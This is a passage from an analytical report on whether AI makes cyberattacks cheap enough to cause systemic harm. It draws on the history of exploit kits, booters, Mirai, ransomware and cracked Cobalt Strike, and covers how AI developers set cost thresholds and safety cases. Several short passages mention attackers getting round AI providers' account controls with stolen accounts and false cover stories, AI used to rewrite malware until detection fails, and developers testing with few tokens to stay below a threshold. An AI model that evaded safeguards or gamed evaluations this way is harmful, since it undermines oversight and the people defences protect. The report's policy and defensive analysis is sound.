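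In the MOVEit attacks, a criminal group called Clop used a zero-day to copy files from servers running the program, then threatened to publish them. Many victims had never installed MOVEit, but their payroll or pension provider had. The victim counts come from the security company Emsisoft. Multiplying 95 million people by IBM's 2023 average cost of $165 per stolen record gives nearly $16 billion, but that average comes from much smaller thefts and probably doesn't apply to one this large.

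The CrowdStrike outage came from a faulty update to the company's security software, not an attack. Windows computers that received the update crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, so recovery took days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The loss estimate, from the insurer Parametrix, covers only Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft.

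Novelty was therefore a poor guide to which events became systemic. Two of the attacks used a flaw that already had a patch, the MOVEit flaw was of a type that programmers had known about for decades, and the fourth event wasn't an attack. The history of WannaCry does give the novelty criterion some support, because its exploit was a zero-day that only a few specialists had before it became available to everyone. Security researchers widely believe that the exploit came from the US National Security Agency, which had kept the flaw secret. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, and hackers published the exploit in April.

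The 5,000 firms in the hypothetical attack also shared a weakness, because they all ran the same remote-access program. Agents that can attack every customer of one supplier in a week make such weaknesses more dangerous. Verizon found that third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48% of the breaches it studied, 60% more than a year earlier.

### How authorities and insurers define systemic cyber risk

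International financial regulators define systemic risk as the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system will disrupt financial services in a way that could seriously hurt the wider economy. By this definition, a two-day failure of a payment network might be systemic even if nobody stole anything, while a very expensive theft from one bank isn't if its customers can still pay their bills. The World Economic Forum's 2016 definition also covers other sectors. It describes an event in one part of a critical infrastructure, with effects that spread to related parts and significantly harm public health, safety, the economy or national security.

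Insurers worry about accumulation, or many customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every loss depends on the failure of one shared program, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. This gives insurers a reason to limit their exposure. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function.

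The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body backed by the insurance industry, grades events from one to five by their cost and the number of organisations they affect. It put the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in category three. The attackers broke into one company, but the attack cost an estimated £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers.

#### What financial authorities said about AI in 2026

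In May 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* that AI could expose many financial institutions at once because they rely on common software and providers. A cyberattack could become a "macro-financial shock" in which payments stop, customers lose confidence, and institutions short of cash sell assets at whatever price they can get. The IMF saw some protection in the limited availability of the strongest models and in specialised financial software that outsiders can't easily study, but expected both to weaken quickly.

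A month later, Adrian and colleagues, writing for the IMF in their own names, came close to stating the cost criterion. They argued that the main danger to financial stability comes less from new types of attack than from attackers finding and exploiting flaws faster, more often and across more targets. Zero-days still matter under this argument, because an unknown flaw in a widely used cloud service is the kind of shared weakness they describe.

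Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee much the same in July, writing that AI may change the "speed, scale and economics" of an existing risk (Bailey 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). He was more cautious about what attackers could do at that point, because the strongest models were costly to use at scale, only trusted partners had full access to them, and success in a test environment didn't prove that the models could reliably attack well-defended targets.

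Bailey also described how AI could cause systemic harm without any attackers. If AI finds many more flaws, banks and their suppliers have to test and install patches much faster, and hurried changes to connected systems can cause outages. The CrowdStrike failure shows how large such an outage can be. The Bank plans to give more weight in its stress tests to disruption that hits several firms at once, and is considering whether critical systems need a stand-in facility that can provide a minimum service.

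### Can AI help defenders keep up?

Defenders can use AI to detect intruders, sort alerts and write patches, so more attacks don't necessarily mean longer queues. Defenders who only kept pace would even close cases sooner. If 95 cases arrived each day and responders could close 100, using AI to double both numbers would halve the average time between a case's arrival and its closure, from 4.8 hours to 2.4. But if arrivals doubled while capacity rose by only half, the backlog would grow by 40 cases a day.

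The exploitation figures for early 2026 are fairly encouraging. Garrity reports that the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 published flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that AI has so far helped defenders fix flaws more than it has helped attackers exploit them before they are fixed, and that its dangers have been "overhyped" relative to the evidence.

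This evidence has gaps. Attackers often take months to start using a flaw, so the 10% may grow. The 1,061 flaws include only those that people reported, and criminals who find a flaw with AI don't report it. Most importantly for the cost criterion, Garrity counts flaws rather than victims, so the total wouldn't change if a gang used AI to break into ten times as many firms through the same flaw. Google's smaller count of exploited flaws also rose much faster in 2026 than VulnCheck's.

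Finding flaws also helps only if somebody repairs them, and many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. The queue formula applies to them too. If a maintainer can handle ten reports a week and receives nine, each will take a week on average to be dealt with. At 12 a week, the backlog grows by about 100 a year, and false reports take up time that real ones need. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, says that such backlogs have forced some programmes for reporting flaws to close, including the one run by cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. By the middle of 2026, only 126 of Anthropic's more than 23,000 reported findings had led to an entry in the CVE catalogue, according to Garrity, who knew of attacks using only one of them.

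Patches then have to be installed, and AI helps less with this when organisations must test each change and wait for a suitable time to install it. In their *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*, Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told financial firms to consider defences, including automated and AI-enabled ones, that work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks. Large banks may manage this, but Adrian and colleagues doubt that AI defence will fully offset the risk, because it needs good data and well-connected systems that many firms and countries lack.

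Murphy and Stone make a similar point about firms that invest little in security. They use earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment on both sides tends to help attackers when overall spending is low and defenders when it is high. A rich company can search for nearly every flaw in its systems, while a poorly defended one fixes a few and leaves attackers many others. AI could therefore make the best-defended organisations safer and still increase total harm, especially if those organisations depend on weaker suppliers.

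### Signs that volume has become systemic

Several changes would suggest that many ordinary attacks were turning into something worse:

- **Help takes longer to arrive.** Response companies turn clients away, or their waiting times rise faster than their caseload. A backlog that doesn't clear between one wave of attacks and the next would be a particularly bad sign.
- **Old flaws stay open.** The share of known-exploited flaws still unrepaired after four weeks rises well above the 35% that Qualys found in 2025, while attackers start using patched flaws sooner.
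- **Each flaw claims more victims.** Attackers reach hundreds of organisations through one flaw within days, even if the number of flaws in use hardly changes.
- **Organisations that nobody attacked lose service.** Shops can't take cards or hospitals cancel appointments because a supplier is down.
- **Insurance claims arrive together.** Customers in unrelated industries claim in the same week for the same cause, and insurers respond by excluding more events or raising prices.

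Some of these signs can have innocent causes. Response companies may be short of staff because people have left, and claims may rise only because more firms have bought insurance. A more direct test is to compare the average loss per victim in busy and quiet months. If 1,000 attacks cost $60 million in an ordinary month and 2,000 cost $120 million in a busy one, the attacks are probably still separate. If the 2,000 cost $200 million, the average loss has risen from $60,000 to $100,000, and overload or a shared failure may be the reason. Attackers might also have switched to richer targets that month, so the comparison should use firms of similar size that suffered the same kind of attack.

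## What happened when earlier attack tools became cheap

The cost criterion is based on the assumption that cheaper attacks lead to more attacks and more harm. There are about 20 years of evidence on this assumption, because criminals could buy, rent or download cheap attack tools long before they had AI. Each tool made one part of an attack cheaper, such as writing an exploit or infecting a computer. Researchers have counted the resulting attacks and infections fairly well, but they have rarely measured the losses.

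### Published exploit code

Metasploit is a free program, first released in 2003, that collects exploits in a common format. The user picks one, enters the target's address and chooses what to do after getting in. The program is popular with penetration testers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses by attacking their systems, and criminals use it too. Writing an exploit for a published flaw can take weeks, while running one from Metasploit takes minutes.

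Even so, attackers ignore most flaws. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found records of attacks on 921 (3.7%) of 25,159 vulnerabilities from June 2016 to June 2018. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared Symantec's records of real attacks with Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, and with exploit kits sold on criminal markets. A flaw's presence in the archive was an unreliable sign that attackers used it, but attackers did use the flaws in the kits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) also calls the link between published code and attacks loose, because attackers never use much of the published code and often use unpublished code.

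Whether an exploit is used in attacks seems to depend more on criminal interest than on whether code exists. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that exploits discussed more on one Russian-language criminal market were more likely to appear in attacks. But criminals presumably discuss and package the flaws they already want to use, so these studies can't show how many attacks the packaging caused.

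The strongest sign that publication increases attacks comes from a study that *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises. Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. But disclosure usually brings a patch as well as technical details, so many of the later attacks would have failed. The study also can't separate the effect of exploit code from the effect of announcing the flaw.

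### Exploit kits and paid installation

An exploit kit automates attacks on people who visit a web page. It checks each visitor's browser and plug-ins, picks an exploit that should work and installs whatever malicious software the customer has supplied. In 2012, customers could rent Blackhole, the most popular kit, for $50 to $500 depending on the length of the rental, with hosting and updates included. Prices didn't always fall. A licence for Phoenix, a rival kit, rose from $400 in 2009 to $2,200.

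For *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012), Grier, Ballard and colleagues examined 77,000 malicious web addresses, most from Google's Safe Browsing service, and ran the more than 10,000 programs that these pages tried to install. At least 32 families of malware spread through the pages, and 29% of the addresses used the Blackhole exploit kit. Criminals who could steal passwords or sell fake antivirus software no longer had to know how to break into a browser.

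Some criminals paid a service to infect computers for them rather than run a kit themselves. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four such services between August 2010 and February 2011. Their programs imitated the services' own software and collected more than a million files that customers had paid to have installed. The operators of 12 of the 20 most common malware families at the time had bought infections. The services charged $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the most sought-after countries and $7 to $8 in the least popular ones. At those prices, someone who lost a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to the police could buy a new one.

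The studies of kits and installation services measured infections and traffic, not victims' losses. A later study, *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, suggests that volume depended on more than price. It looked at companies that bundle software such as ad injectors and browser hijackers with other downloads. Their customers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation, much more than most of the malware prices, yet the networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Buyers probably still met the profit condition because they could earn enough from advertising and subscriptions to cover the higher price, with less risk than a thief runs.

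#### How defenders responded to the kits

Google's Safe Browsing warned people away from malicious pages, but attackers kept switching domains, and the median domain hosting exploits stayed active for only 2.5 hours. Google had listed 22% of these domains directly, mostly the longer-lived ones, and half of those had been receiving visitors for at least 17 hours before Google flagged them. Grier and colleagues recommended concentrating on the exploit kits themselves, because there were only a handful and each had recognisable web addresses. They identified ten groups of addresses that covered 92% of Google's list.

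The kits' authors were also worth pursuing, although Grier and colleagues warned that other kits could replace any that disappeared. In January 2013, Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author was spending his profits on custom exploits for a more expensive and exclusive kit, so sales of a cheap mass-market tool were now funding less common attacks. Russian police arrested Blackhole's author that October and the kit soon faded, but other kits took over its customers. Kits declined for good only around 2016, after more arrests in Russia and once browsers had largely stopped automatically running vulnerable plug-ins such as Java and Flash.

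### Denial of service for hire

Websites called booters sell denial-of-service attacks to people with no technical skill. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20 and can knock a home connection or an unprotected website offline. Many buyers are young, and they often target people they are playing online games against.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues used two sources to test whether police action reduced these attacks. One was five years of records from decoy machines that booters unknowingly used to bounce traffic at their victims. The other was the running attack totals that booters display on their websites to attract customers. They used the long-term trend and the season to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then looked for periods when the actual number fell well below the estimate.

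The underlying trend from June 2016 to April 2019 was growth of about 1% a week, which compounds to nearly 70% a year. Several events interrupted it:

- In October 2016, the forum HackForums closed its section for booters, and attacks fell by about 30% for 13 weeks.
- In April 2018, police seized the website of one large booter, Webstresser. After a fortnight's delay, attacks fell by about 21% for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police.
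- In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by about 32% for ten weeks.

If attacks are 32% lower for ten weeks, the yearly total falls by only about 6%. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), an independent study of the December operation, also found a temporary reduction and reported that one booter soon reopened under a new domain.

A much cheaper intervention may have been more efficient. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought search adverts warning people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on the UK stopped growing, while the number on the United States grew faster than before. The comparison is fairly good because the two countries had followed similar trends. However, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the effect disappeared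 soon after the adverts stopped.

Vu and colleagues also measured a larger operation, which began in December 2022 with the seizure of 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters. Attack volume fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks. Part of the fall may have been seasonal, since two of the four datasets also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021 without any such operation. Twenty-three of the 48 booters never returned, and those that did got 80% to 90% less web traffic. Total attacks recovered anyway, probably because customers went to new services. When police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, every affected booter returned, in a median of two days, and the number of attacks did not clearly change.

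Neither study measured victims' losses. Half or more of the attacks in earlier research lasted under five minutes, and most victims in several countries were home users, so the average loss was probably small. A few attacks were much worse. Reports called the September 2016 Mirai attack on the security journalist Brian Krebs the largest recorded at the time.

### The release of Mirai's source code

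Mirai hijacked cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a list of 62 common usernames and passwords. On 30 September 2016, its author posted the source code on HackForums, apparently fearing arrest and wanting an innocent explanation for having a copy. Anyone could then build a similar botnet without writing the software.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the botnet from August 2016 to February 2017 using a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact such addresses, so Mirai's random scanning stood out. As a shortcut, Mirai's programmers had also put the target's address in a field that normally holds a random number, which let the researchers tell its scans from almost all others.

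After Mirai's source code was released, the researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many competing operators. They counted 15,194 attacks between late September and the end of February, or about 100 a day. Three weeks after the release, one of the new groups, with no visible link to the original botnet, attacked the internet company Dyn and caused Mirai's best-known outage.

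It is less clear that the release led to more infected devices. SecurityWeek reported an estimate by the network company Level3 that the number had more than doubled to nearly 500,000. Antonakakis and colleagues, who counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour, found 200,000 to 300,000 for most of the autumn. Their count reached 600,000 only briefly, at the end of November, when one variant began using a flaw in home routers. Level3 watched the control servers, so the two methods may have counted different things. Mirai also removed rival programs from the devices it infected, so new operators were partly competing for the same vulnerable devices, and infections may not have grown in proportion to the number of attackers.

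Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack, and by late February the botnets had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. One Colombian network lost 98.5% of its infections, probably because the operator intervened. Police had arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack by then. But the code was still available, and Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes dozens of variants that unrelated people were running nearly ten years later. In early 2025, Mirai traffic was the third most common type of network-layer denial-of-service attack that Cloudflare recorded. Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords, which addresses the original weakness, took effect only in April 2024.

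### Ransomware as a service

In ransomware as a service, a developer maintains the software, the payment site and a site for leaking stolen files. Customers called affiliates break into organisations and give the developer a share of each ransom. An affiliate doesn't have to write ransomware or run a payment system, but still has to get into the victim's network or buy access from someone who has already broken in.

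Ransomware sold as a service is the clearest case of cheaper tools and rising payments. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that victims paid roughly $200 million in 2019 and more than $1 billion in 2023. The service model was only one cause of the increase, since gangs also moved from home computers to companies that could pay more and began threatening to publish stolen data. In 2024, payments fell by about a third, partly because more victims refused to pay, even though the gangs' leak sites listed more victims than in any previous year. Gangs can exaggerate these lists, however, and payments leave out most of the damage.

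A single affiliate can also cause large losses. In February 2024, only two months after the FBI disrupted the ALPHV group's infrastructure, an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. Change Healthcare's owner paid a $22 million ransom, and the attack cost it roughly $3 billion that year.

Police had more success with LockBit, then the most active ransomware provider. In February 2024, an operation led by the NCA took over its website and collected information about its affiliates. The NCA later said that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and LockBit attacks in the UK by 73%. LockBit reopened within days, but some affiliates no longer trusted it. Others moved to rival providers, so the fall in LockBit's attacks overstates the fall in all ransomware attacks.

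### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that penetration testers use to control computers inside a network, move between them and hide the traffic, as a real intruder would. A licence costs thousands of dollars a year, and the seller vets its customers. Criminals avoided both the price and the vetting by using cracked copies with the licence checks removed.

The email security company Proofpoint reported that criminal use of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for security testing, rose by 161% between 2019 and 2020. Microsoft later linked cracked copies of the tool to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The attacks caused real losses, but nobody has estimated how many would have failed, or never happened, if the criminals had needed to write their own tool.

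Defenders made progress by targeting unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike. In 2022, Google published 165 rules for detecting leaked versions. Those versions were usually out of date, so the rules could avoid flagging the current one. In 2023, Microsoft and Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, got a US court order to take down servers running cracked copies. A police operation in 2024 took down nearly 600 more internet addresses. Fortra, which has a reputation to protect, said in 2025 that unauthorised copies had fallen by 80% in two years. But some criminals had switched to similar tools, including free ones that have no licence to enforce.

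### The dispute over publishing offensive tools

Security researchers disagree about whether to publish tools like Metasploit and the exploits they include. Supporters say defenders need working code to test patches and write detection rules. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) describes a cybersecurity norm that full disclosure should typically include the code other ethical researchers need. It criticises research on attacks against language-processing systems for often failing to follow this norm, since 36% of the papers it sampled had no usable public code. Defenders then have to rebuild each attack themselves, which may give criminals time to use it first.

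Opponents reply that criminals get the same code and save the same work. Tenable's *A Look at the Vulnerability-to-Exploit Supply Chain* describes how suppliers pass exploits from their writers to services that add them to both testing frameworks and exploit kits. Attackers also benefit sooner, because they can use a new exploit the same day, while a defender who has tested it still has to install the patch, which often takes weeks.

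Much of the disagreement over publishing exploits is about which attackers matter. A well-funded intelligence agency can write its own exploits, so publishing them hardly helps it. A criminal with little skill may be unable to attack without published code. Someone who worries mostly about the agency will see publication as helping defenders, while someone who protects small firms will see it as helping criminals. The research supports both sides to some extent, because most published code goes unused but a small part may be used in a very large number of attacks.

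Researchers can reduce the conflict by announcing a flaw, waiting until most users have had a chance to patch, and only then publishing the code. This helps less when attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, as the AI system exploit_agent does. Withholding an exploit also protects fewer people if attackers can get one for only a few dollars.

### Volume, losses and the time defences took

The number of attacks usually rose more clearly than losses did. Booter attacks grew quickly but mostly caused short interruptions, and in 2024 ransomware gangs claimed more victims but collected less money. This fits the earlier calculation that cheaper attacks mainly add poorer victims. But the averages don't reflect attacks like those on Dyn and Change Healthcare, in which people disrupted whole sectors using tools that others had written. Losses also don't always lag behind the number of attacks,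 as ransomware payments grew about fivefold between 2019 and 2023.

When attackers relied on suppliers for their tools, police could act against those suppliers. A booter needs a website, adverts, payment accounts and servers, and people to maintain them. In a conference presentation, Collier and colleagues recommended targeting the people who manage the servers, because the work takes some skill but is tedious and low-status. Most of the seizures had an effect for only weeks, though. The effects lasted longer when police also damaged trust in the supplier, as with LockBit, or kept up the pressure for years, as with Cobalt Strike. Once Mirai's code was public, attackers could use it without a supplier whom police could arrest.

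The dates in the table are approximate.

| Tool | Widely available from | When use fell substantially | What seems to have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits | 2006 | About 2016 | Safer browsers, fewer plug-ins, arrests |
| Denial of service for hire | Early 2010s | Only for weeks at a time | Seizures, adverts and the closure of a marketplace, all temporarily |
| Mirai | September 2016 | February 2017, but variants remain | Patches and action by network operators |
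| Ransomware as a service | About 2016 | Payments fell in 2024 | Police operations and victims refusing to pay |
| Cracked Cobalt Strike | About 2019 | 2023 to 2025 | Detection rules, court orders, server takedowns |

Defences adapted, but often only after years, which was too late for the people attacked in the meantime. Recovery was quickest when one organisation could fix many devices at once, as Deutsche Telekom did with its routers. Small firms that each look after their own computers have no organisation that can do this for them.

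### Where the comparison with AI fails

A fixed tool leaves recognisable traces. Researchers identified Mirai by its scans, exploit kits by their web addresses and cracked copies of Cobalt Strike by their code. Long before AI, criminals tried to avoid this by repackaging their programs. Caballero and colleagues found that malware authors did so every 11 days on average, and some did it twice a day. But repackaging changes only a program's appearance, so defenders could still recognise its behaviour. An AI agent can also change its methods, for example by trying a different route after a defence blocks one. One Russian-speaking espionage group has already automated part of this adaptation by having AI rewrite its software until security products stopped detecting it. Agents still need control servers and generate network traffic, so some traces will remain.

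Earlier tools also needed people to adapt and maintain them. If an exploit in Metasploit fails because the target runs an unusual version, someone has to adapt the exploit, and many criminals can't. Mirai spread to new kinds of devices only because programmers kept adding to it. An AI agent can do some of that work, as the agents at the East Asian universities did when they gave up on passwords and found a new flaw. It could also take over tedious jobs such as looking after a booter's servers, which might remove the weak point that Collier and colleagues identified.

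AI companies also differ from booter owners, who hide from the police and want customers who attack people. An AI company usually does neither, and it can close an attacker's account without waiting for a court order. This should make misuse of a closed model easier to interrupt than attacks through a booter, although some attackers have got round such controls with stolen accounts and false cover stories.

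Open-weight models are closer to Mirai after its code was released in September 2016, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. They may be easier to control in one way, since the strongest ones need expensive computers, which a criminal may have to rent from a company that can refuse. Mirai ran for free on its victims' cameras. But open-weight models are worse in another way, because an exploit loses value as people install the patch for it, while a model can look for new flaws and will remain useful to attackers as long as its fixed level of skill can beat some targets.

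## Why a threshold on cost is hard to set, and how it can be done

Attacks became more frequent after earlier hacking tools became cheap, so it makes sense to track how much AI lowers the cost of an attack. Setting a threshold is harder because a developer has to decide what counts as the cost, whose cost to measure and what to compare it with, and each choice can change whether the same model crosses the threshold.

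The table shows this for a hypothetical model whose agents do all the work of breaking into a company, so an attempt costs the same whoever runs it. Each attempt costs $500 and one in 50 succeeds, so each success costs $25,000 on average. Without AI, an expert team spends $10,000 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, while a small criminal spends $4,000 and succeeds one time in 100. The rule treats a model as a hazard if it makes attacks at least ten times cheaper.

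| What the rule compares | Before | With the new model | Times cheaper | Hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team's cost per attempt, tools of 2021 | $10,000 | $500 | 20 | Yes |
| Expert team's cost per success, tools of 2021 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 4 | No |
| Expert team's cost per dollar gained, tools of 2021 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1 | No |
| Small criminal's cost per success, tools of 2021 | $400,000 | $25,000 | 16 | Yes |
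| Small criminal's cost per success, today's tools without generative AI | $200,000 | $25,000 | 8 | No |
| Small criminal's cost per success, best AI model already available | $40,000 | $25,000 | 1.6 | No |

### Which cost, and whose

The cost per attempt is the easiest to measure, but it leaves out failures. The agents' attempts cost a twentieth as much as the expert team's but succeed only a fifth as often, so each success costs a quarter as much.

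The cost per dollar gained may hardly change as attacks become cheaper, though it seems closer to what a criminal cares about. When attacks become cheaper, criminals add poorer victims, which lowers the average gain. In the earlier Pareto calculation, the poorest victim worth attacking is worth exactly the cost per success, and the average worthwhile victim is worth α/(α − 1) times as much. The cost per dollar gained is therefore (α − 1)/α, or 50 cents at α = 2, however cheap the attack becomes. A rule based on this figure would never take effect, even if the number of victims rose a hundredfold.

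Cost per success is the best of these measures because it determines which victims are worth attacking, but it takes many runs to measure well. Suppose a run on a practice network costs $100 and two runs in ten succeed. Each success then costs $500, a tenth of the $5,000 that a human expert would cost. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate that two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The true cost per success could therefore be between about $180 and $3,300, which is 28 to 1.5 times cheaper than the expert. Even 20 successes in 100 runs would leave a range of about 6 to 15 times cheaper, which includes the tenfold threshold.

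The choice of attacker matters because people with different skills gain different things from the same model. An expert team already succeeds fairly often, so AI mostly saves it time. A small-time criminal fails so often without AI that the saving per success is much larger. For attackers who almost never succeeded before, like the novices in the RAND experiment, the ratio of cost per success with and without AI is meaningless.

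*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Magic uses a cost ratio for experts but not for students. Its policy covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. For a talented computer science undergraduate, Magic instead considers whether three months and $1 million of computing would give that person a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

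Meta compares the cost of using AI with the price of criminal services on the black market. This gives a baseline even for a criminal who could never do the work alone, but the sellers use AI too. If AI cuts their price from $20,000 to $2,000, a new model that does the job for $1,000 appears only to halve the cost, although the attack now costs a twentieth of what it did before the sellers used AI.

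The threshold should probably measure different attackers' costs for different targets. A small-time criminal's costs matter most for dental practices and hauliers, while an expert team's costs matter most for hospital groups and power companies. A single cost ratio for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

### Which baseline

OpenAI has used the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, and Google has used a world without generative AI. The two differ because ordinary hacking tools have also improved since 2021. In the table, those improvements halve the small criminal's cost, and measuring against a 2021 baseline wrongly counts that saving as an effect of AI. Both baselines also become harder to measure each year. An evaluator can pay people to attack a practice network without AI, but fewer skilled people will be used to working that way, and the defences will have changed.

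Comparing a model with others already available is easier, since the evaluator only has to run both. But developers can then use each release to justify the next, as in the example of the student and the practice networks. Under a rule that flags a tenfold cut in cost, four successive releases that each cut it threefold would all pass, although together they cut it 81-fold. A company can also compare its model with a rival's latest release instead of its own. Jackson and colleagues warn that this practice can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use widely varying baselines, including human performance, and that this inconsistency causes its own problems.

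OpenAI and Google can both take rival models into account once a model has crossed a threshold, which is the right stage for the comparison. In the table, withholding the new model protects few people if criminals can already download the older one and use it to get into a company for $40,000. A developer can use this comparison to judge how much withholding its model would achieve, but not whether the two models are dangerous. It also matters whether criminals can get the older model, since its developer may sell it only to customers it has checked.

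### How many more attacks?

Even a perfect measurement of the saving wouldn't show how much harm to expect. A simple way to link the two is to assume that when an attack becomes k times cheaper, the number of attacks rises by a factor of

k^ε

where the exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly attackers respond. At ε = 1, halving the cost doubles the number of attacks. The earlier calculation with Pareto exponents of 1.2 and 2 gave the growth in worthwhile targets, but actual attacks may grow more slowly, because criminals are scarce, money is hard to launder and defenders react. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 is a plausible guess.

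| Attack becomes | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times cheaper | 1.7 times as many attacks | 3 times | 5.2 times |
| 10 times cheaper | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |

If evaluators know only that the cost has fallen by a factor of three to ten and that the exponent ε is between 0.5 and 1.5, the number of attacks could rise by a factor of 1.7 to 32. Most of that range comes from ε. For a tenfold saving, moving ε from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the estimate by ten, whereas at ε = 1 the uncertainty about the saving changes it only about threefold. Good records of how criminals respond to falling prices would therefore help more than another round of tests on the model.

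The range for harm is wider still. Suppose criminals carry out 10,000 successful attacks of some kind each year, and the average victim loses $200,000, for a total of $2 billion. If attacks rise by a factor of 1.7 and the new victims are small firms that lose $50,000 each, the extra harm is about $0.4 billion. If attacks rise 32-fold and the new victims lose as much as the old ones, it is about $61 billion. Even the higher figure is below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the lower one is less than many companies spend on security. A cost figure alone therefore can't show that severe harm is likely.

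### Simple tests: a fixed ratio or a removed bottleneck

One advantage of a fixed ratio, such as Magic's tenfold cut, is that an outsider can check it. Jackson and colleagues treat it as a sign that developers can make their thresholds measurable, and they could not find out why OpenAI dropped its twofold version. But a ratio ignores the starting price. Cutting the cost of a scam from $50 to $5 and cutting the cost of an attack on a power grid from $10 million to $1 million are both tenfold cuts, though their consequences are very different. A ratio also gives no probability of harm, which is why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a score of zero for quantified risk tolerance to a framework with the same core wording as Magic's.

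An alternative that is easier to apply is to name a bottleneck and test whether a model removes it. Anterola and colleagues propose a version of this as a minimum for all developers. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete The Last Ones, the practice network with 32 steps, from start to finish. They fix the budget at 100 million tokens because a tenfold increase in tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a limit. Without a fixed budget, a developer could stay below the threshold by testing with few tokens.

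The rule for dealing with luck needs work. It requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one noisy result can't decide the matter. But with the method used, a single success is always enough to meet that requirement. One completion in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end above 5% would solve the problem, because a model would then need at least three completions in ten runs.

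Any rule based on ten runs can also miss a model that rarely succeeds but is still useful to criminals. A model that completes the network one time in 20 would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time. At $85 a run, a criminal using it would still pay only about $1,700 per success.

A bottleneck test also works only once. After a model has removed the need for a skilled person inside the network, the next model may do the same work at a hundredth of the price without crossing another threshold. By then, the need to negotiate with victims or launder money may limit attacks, and tests on a practice network don't measure either.

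### Arguing that a model is safe

A developer could instead explain why a model's risk is acceptable and let others look for weaknesses in the explanation. Engineers in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation call this a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for cyber risk, in which the developer argues that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards.

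The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides it into claims about conventional attacks and novel ones, then supports each claim with evidence. For conventional attacks, the argument proceeds as follows:

1. The developer lists the easiest ways to cause serious harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure.
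2. It chooses tests that stand in for the real work, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and gives evidence that they are good substitutes.
3. It tests the model alone, under human supervision or in the hands of volunteers.
4. It shows that the model doesn't raise the attacker to the next level of skill, for instance from non-expert to apprentice.

The developer also records possible objections to each step, which Goemans and colleagues call defeaters. A critic might object that the challenges are much easier than attacking a real network. This makes a safety case more informative than a single score, because readers can see which assumption they disagree with.

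Goemans and colleagues chose to state their threshold in words. They thought nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical threshold, so tying test scores to a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allowed. They admit that the wording leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

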